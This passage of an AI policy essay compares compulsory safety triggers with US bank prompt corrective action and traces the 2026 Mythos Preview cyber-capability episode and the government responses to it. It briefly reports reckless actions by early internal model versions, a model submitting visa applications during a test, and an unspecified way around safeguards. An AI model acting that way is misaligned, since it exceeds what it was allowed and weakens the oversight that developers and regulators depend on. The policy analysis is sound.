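US banking law shows what can happen when a legislature makes the response compulsory. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, which increased the eventual losses. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take set steps as a bank loses capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Regulators use several measures of capital, and the table shows the simplest, capital as a share of the bank's total assets.

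| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main required response |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulators add stronger measures, such as making the bank raise capital or sell itself |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Regulators generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

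*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the system had worked in the financial crisis. Regulators had used it about ten times as often since 2008 as before. But every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, which the system was meant to protect. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

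That comparison leaves out banks that raised capital and survived, so it probably understates the system's value. Most of the regulators and others GAO consulted saw benefits, including more orderly closures and a reason for banks to hold more capital.

GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late indicator. Bad loans, falling earnings and poor management usually appear before capital drops, and by the time it does, it may be too late to save the bank. Regulators often noticed these problems well before a bank failed and had the power to act, but used that power inconsistently. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers that would require action.

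A measurement can also go wrong because someone adjusts it. The Treasury Department's inspector general found that in 2008 a federal regulator allowed IndyMac, a California lender, to count $18 million it received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the highest capital category on paper, but the bank failed that July.

Both problems would be worse for AI regulators. Banks report capital in dollars under established accounting rules, whereas AI developers and evaluators still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities. Zinner reports that Anthropic conceded in its November filing that much of its evidence about accelerating research was "derived from lagging indicators". Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, since the company can declare the threshold met based on what it expects. A compulsory trigger that counted only past results would remove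 that option.

### Comparing the remedies

A law that binds all rivals addresses the fear of being overtaken, which better measurement and stronger promises cannot do. Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own. But those policies contained ways out of their commitments, and competition can also spread weaker standards. A law removes this problem only for the developers it covers, so foreign rivals could still be an excuse for weakening the law.

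Outside judges address the developer's conflict of interest in deciding whether its own model has crossed a threshold. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would wait for a 50% chance of danger, while a judge acting for society would step in at 10%. Under its current policy, Anthropic will publish outside reviewers' comments in some circumstances, but the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Reviewers who can only comment cannot close the gap between 50% and 10%. The judge needs both the power to act and a duty to do so, because bank regulators were independent of the banks and still hesitated.

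Smaller steps make a company more likely to do at least part of what it promised. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. The goal was not trivial, since the company had only moderate confidence at the start that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

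Some achievable goals mean much less. By April, Anthropic had met another of its goals, to launch ambitious research projects on security. But a company can launch a project without making anything more secure, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Small steps therefore need measurable results. They should also lead towards the protection the danger requires, or a company could meet every target and still be unprepared.

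Penalties have to outweigh what a company gains by carrying on. Suppose stopping would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business, and an authority has a 50% chance of discovering a breach. A fine then has to exceed $4 billion to make breaking the rule unprofitable. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines in California and the EU are both far below that amount. The daily fines in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would total only $90 million for one violation lasting 90 days. A power to block the model is a stronger deterrent because the developer's loss grows with the model's commercial value.

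But Karnofsky found that the more a company loses by crossing a threshold, the stronger its reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Heavy penalties could therefore make the evidence worse if developers still judged their own models. Legislators can reduce this danger by reserving the heaviest penalties for hiding or distorting results, so that a company always loses more by concealing a dangerous model than by reporting it.

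## What happened when AI reached a cyberattack threshold in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, with little human help, could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many of them into working attacks. The company decided not to offer it to the general public. Of the dangers that graduated guardrails are meant to address, this one has arrived most clearly. Dated records show what companies and governments did next, so the episode can be used to test each part of a regime.

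### What the tests had shown

There were earlier signs that this ability was coming. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner hacking tasks, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. But according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even AISI's latest trend, a doubling every 4.7 months.

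Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests the company ran itself. One, Cybench, consists of puzzles from hacking contests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic used, on each of ten attempts, so the test could no longer measure improvement. In a harder test, CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a rough description.

Anthropic also built a test around the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaws in the next version. Anthropic then gave its models 50 groups of crashes from the old version and five attempts at each. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the system card, gives the scores from the card's charts.

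| Test | Design | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (Anthropic) | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox (Anthropic) | 250 attempts to turn known crashes into an attack | 84% | 15.2% |
| Simulated network attack (AISI), average progress | 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a person | 22 steps | 16 steps |
| Same attack, completed in full | Ten attempts | 3 | 0 |

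All of these tests were easier than real attacks. Anthropic removed some of the browser's protections, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, although Mythos Preview still did best when Anthropic removed them. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

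Mythos Preview also failed a second AISI exercise, which simulated an industrial site. About a month later, on 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the industrial exercise in three of ten attempts and the office network exercise in six of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

### From first use to restricted release

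Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the same day the company's rewritten safety policy took effect. The model had looked so capable during training that, before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. The public heard about the model 42 days after staff began using it.

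Anthropic then let a limited number of organisations that maintain important software use the model, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Because the partners needed to do work that resembles attacking, Anthropic monitored them for signs of misuse but did not automatically block their requests. It planned to block the most dangerous requests to later models on general release.

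The table counts days from the first use by staff. By that point the ability existed and Anthropic could test it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits access to partners | 42 |
| 14 April at the latest | AISI publishes its first evaluation | 49 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing | 98 |
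| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two newer Anthropic models | 108 |
| 22 June | OpenAI updates a model that rivals Mythos Preview at hacking | 118 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions | 126 |
| 1 August | The administration finishes its testing framework | 158 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord with the White House | 217 |
| 9 October | The administration tells AI companies to report incidents | 227 |
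| 31 December | Deadline for those six companies to hire outside auditors | 310 |

At AISI's rate of doubling every 4.7 months, hacking ability would grow by a factor of 1.6 in the 98 days before the executive order and 4.5 in the 310 days before the auditors' deadline. At this rate, a government that needs ten months to respond to a warning, rather than the five assumed in the safety-margin example, has to set the trigger at about 1/14 of the danger level instead of 1/6.5.

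### No trigger fired

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its safety policy did not require it to, as a footnote in the system card states. Under the policy, the company assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk from all of them remained low. The card also had a chapter on hacking, but no threshold in the policy obliged Anthropic to act on the results.

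People therefore improvised the most important safety decision of the episode. The decision may have been good, but a company with less money, or with a rival a week behind, could have seen the same results and released the model.

The measure worked better than the trigger. Direct tests of ability detected the change before the public had access to the model, though some showed it much more clearly than others. Mythos Preview scored 16 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, which could have looked like ordinary progress, but its score on the Firefox test was more than five times as high. A regulator who relied on Cybench alone would have learned only that the model had reached the top of the scale.

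AISI's count of completed steps could have given earlier notice. Opus 4.6 never finished the simulated network attack, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps. If a law had set a trigger at half the steps, Opus 4.6 would have reached it, and defenders could have started preparing one model earlier. That trigger is easy to choose in hindsight, and a regulator in 2025 might have chosen a different one, but the information needed to set a useful one existed.

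Outside monitoring was also quick. Anthropic gave the model to government organisations and other testers before the announcement, and AISI published its own results within a week of the announcement. AISI could do this because it had spent three years building progressively harder tests. An institute that had started work in April would have had no earlier results for comparison.

### How much time defenders gained

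Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 83%, though two companies' scores on the same test may not be strictly comparable. By this measure, Anthropic's partners had a lead of 76 days. They had probably lost some of that lead by mid-May, when AISI found that GPT-5.5 was also well above the trend.

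Many defenders had much less time. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations on 2 June. That was only 20 days before OpenAI's update. Organisations outside the programme could still benefit when a partner repaired widely used software, if they installed the repair.

The benefit of the head start depends less on its length than on how many serious flaws the partners fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, before attackers had similar tools. Money also matters, because a model gets further when it can use more tokens. Willison (2026) reports the software writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must now spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A large bank can do that during an 11-week head start, but a small hospital probably can't.

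Any head start is temporary, because the next models are more capable. Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its hacking tests. Anthropic sells the Fable models to the public, with safeguards against misuse. Within the year, protection against public misuse of these abilities had come to depend on filters and monitoring rather than a short list of customers.

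### The June executive order

The administration planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the delay also led to a shorter review period. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but the final version allows up to 30.

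The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* resembles part of a graduated regime. It tells agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

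*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as the groundwork for a compulsory system, since the government could measure when a model had become dangerous. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally. The order sets no date for reviewing the threshold.

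The window also opens late. With Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model for 30 of the 42 days between its first use by Anthropic's staff and its release to partners. Anthropic once allowed itself about that long for a full round of tests and a decision, so the window leaves no time to fix any problems the tests find. The order does not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff.

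Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Other parts of the order bind federal agencies. They had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better tools. These provisions may be the most useful ones for the organisations that gained least from Anthropic's head start.

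### Ten days later

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the directive as the first known use of US export-control powers for this kind of regulation.

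Accounts of the reason differ. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, relays reports that Amazon had told the administration about a way around the safeguards that gave access to Mythos 5, raising fears that China could use it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company understood the concern to be a narrow technique for getting Fable 5 to find flaws, and said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account.

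This was the fastest binding action of the year, taking effect within hours because the legal power already existed. It was a poor example of a trigger, since no published rule specified what kind of weakness would lead to a ban. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Ten days later OpenAI updated its own hacking model with little political resistance, and Axios asked what had actually prompted the action against Anthropic.

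Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes this to safeguards Anthropic had added. The ban had lasted 18 days, so officials were at least able to loosen a strict measure quickly.

### Approval without a licensing law

The administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said that Lutnick had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives pointed out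 in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not yet exist. The administration consented in early July, and OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Both seem right about what happened in practice. For several weeks the government in effect decided who could use the newest models, as a licensing authority does, but it had no published standard, no deadline for decisions and no set procedure for appeals.

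The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it worries that nobody could tell whether it was a security decision or a reprisal, because the administration was already fighting the company in court over a separate dispute with the Defense Department. David Sacks objected on different grounds, warning that limits on access depart from the policy by which the United States was supposed to win the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

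The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Developers cannot prepare for a stricter duty if the threshold that triggers it is secret.

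### The accord and the auditors

On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

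- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring auditors is not a legal requirement. A report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a date carries no penalty. No date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still have kept its promise. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House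 was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The status of the October rule on incidents is less clear. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), citing a State Department spokesman, reports that the rule followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) calls the reporting duty mandatory for all AI companies but says the administration has not specified a penalty. Such a duty needs a statute or an existing power behind it, for the reason Just Security gave in June.

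The export-control directive was the only federal step aimed at developers in 2026 that clearly bound a company, and it lasted 18 days. Congress had passed none of the pending bills by early December, eight months after the announcement.

### Three readings of the episode

People who favour waiting for evidence can find support in these events. Ball had argued that policymakers would act once the danger was clear, and they did, without any legislature having to guess years ahead what it would look like. The president signed an order 56 days after Anthropic's announcement, and ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon.

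But for the first 66 days after the announcement, the public's main protection was one company's decision to hold its model back. If a developer with the same results had published the weights on 7 April, every government action in the table would have come too late to keep attackers from getting the model. Still, the government was better prepared than Ball's argument assumes. The quickest responses came from an institute that already had tests and a department that already had a legal power, as Winter and Bullock would predict.

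The opposite reading is that warnings come too late. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks before the public knew. OpenAI had a comparable model 76 days after the announcement, while the deadline for hiring outside auditors falls almost nine months after it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, drew this lesson from later incidents with AI agents. She wants compulsory incident reports, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and government powers that are ready before the next major incident. The dates support her case for binding rules. They give less support to the idea that nobody could have known. AISI's trend and the results for Opus 4.6 were available earlier, but nobody had a duty to act on them.

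Sceptics think the danger was overstated. Tom's Hardware wrote that the announcement felt like a marketing campaign, and Quinn stressed that AISI could not establish whether the model threatened well-defended systems. An outside tester quoted in the system card found that Mythos Preview could not use any new technique to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The blogger thezvi replied in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had publicly identified many real flaws, and that the world's largest technology and security companies would hardly have joined the programme if the claims were empty.

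The sceptics were right that the evidence in April did not show a threat to well-defended targets. They had a weaker case if they meant that no response was needed. A model that can take over small, badly protected networks is dangerous enough to justify a response, because a great many organisations run such networks. Five weeks later, a newer version of the model also passed the exercise that the first one had failed. And a precaution is not a mistake just because the worst case did not happen while it was in force.

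### Why other dangers may go differently

Hacking is an unusually favourable case for waiting for evidence before imposing restrictions. Software makers can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every user, and defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws first. Giving defenders early access therefore makes the world safer as well as allowing more time to prepare. Early access for friendly laboratories would help much less against biological weapons. A model might suggest a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions.

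The evidence is also much easier to gather. AISI can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, count the steps and repeat the test as often as it likes. No laboratory can do the same with a dangerous virus, and trials with harmless substitutes are slow and may give ambiguous results. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the model's hacking results were so strong that they exhausted nearly all of Anthropic's existing tests, whereas the company judged the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to be low "with substantial uncertainty".

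Restricting which customers can use a model does little to prevent loss of control, because a model that pursues its own aims can do harm inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before any partner had access. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The company described reckless actions by early internal versions and admitted that internal use had exposed problems in its safety processes. The only check designed to catch such behaviour before staff began using the model had lasted 24 hours.
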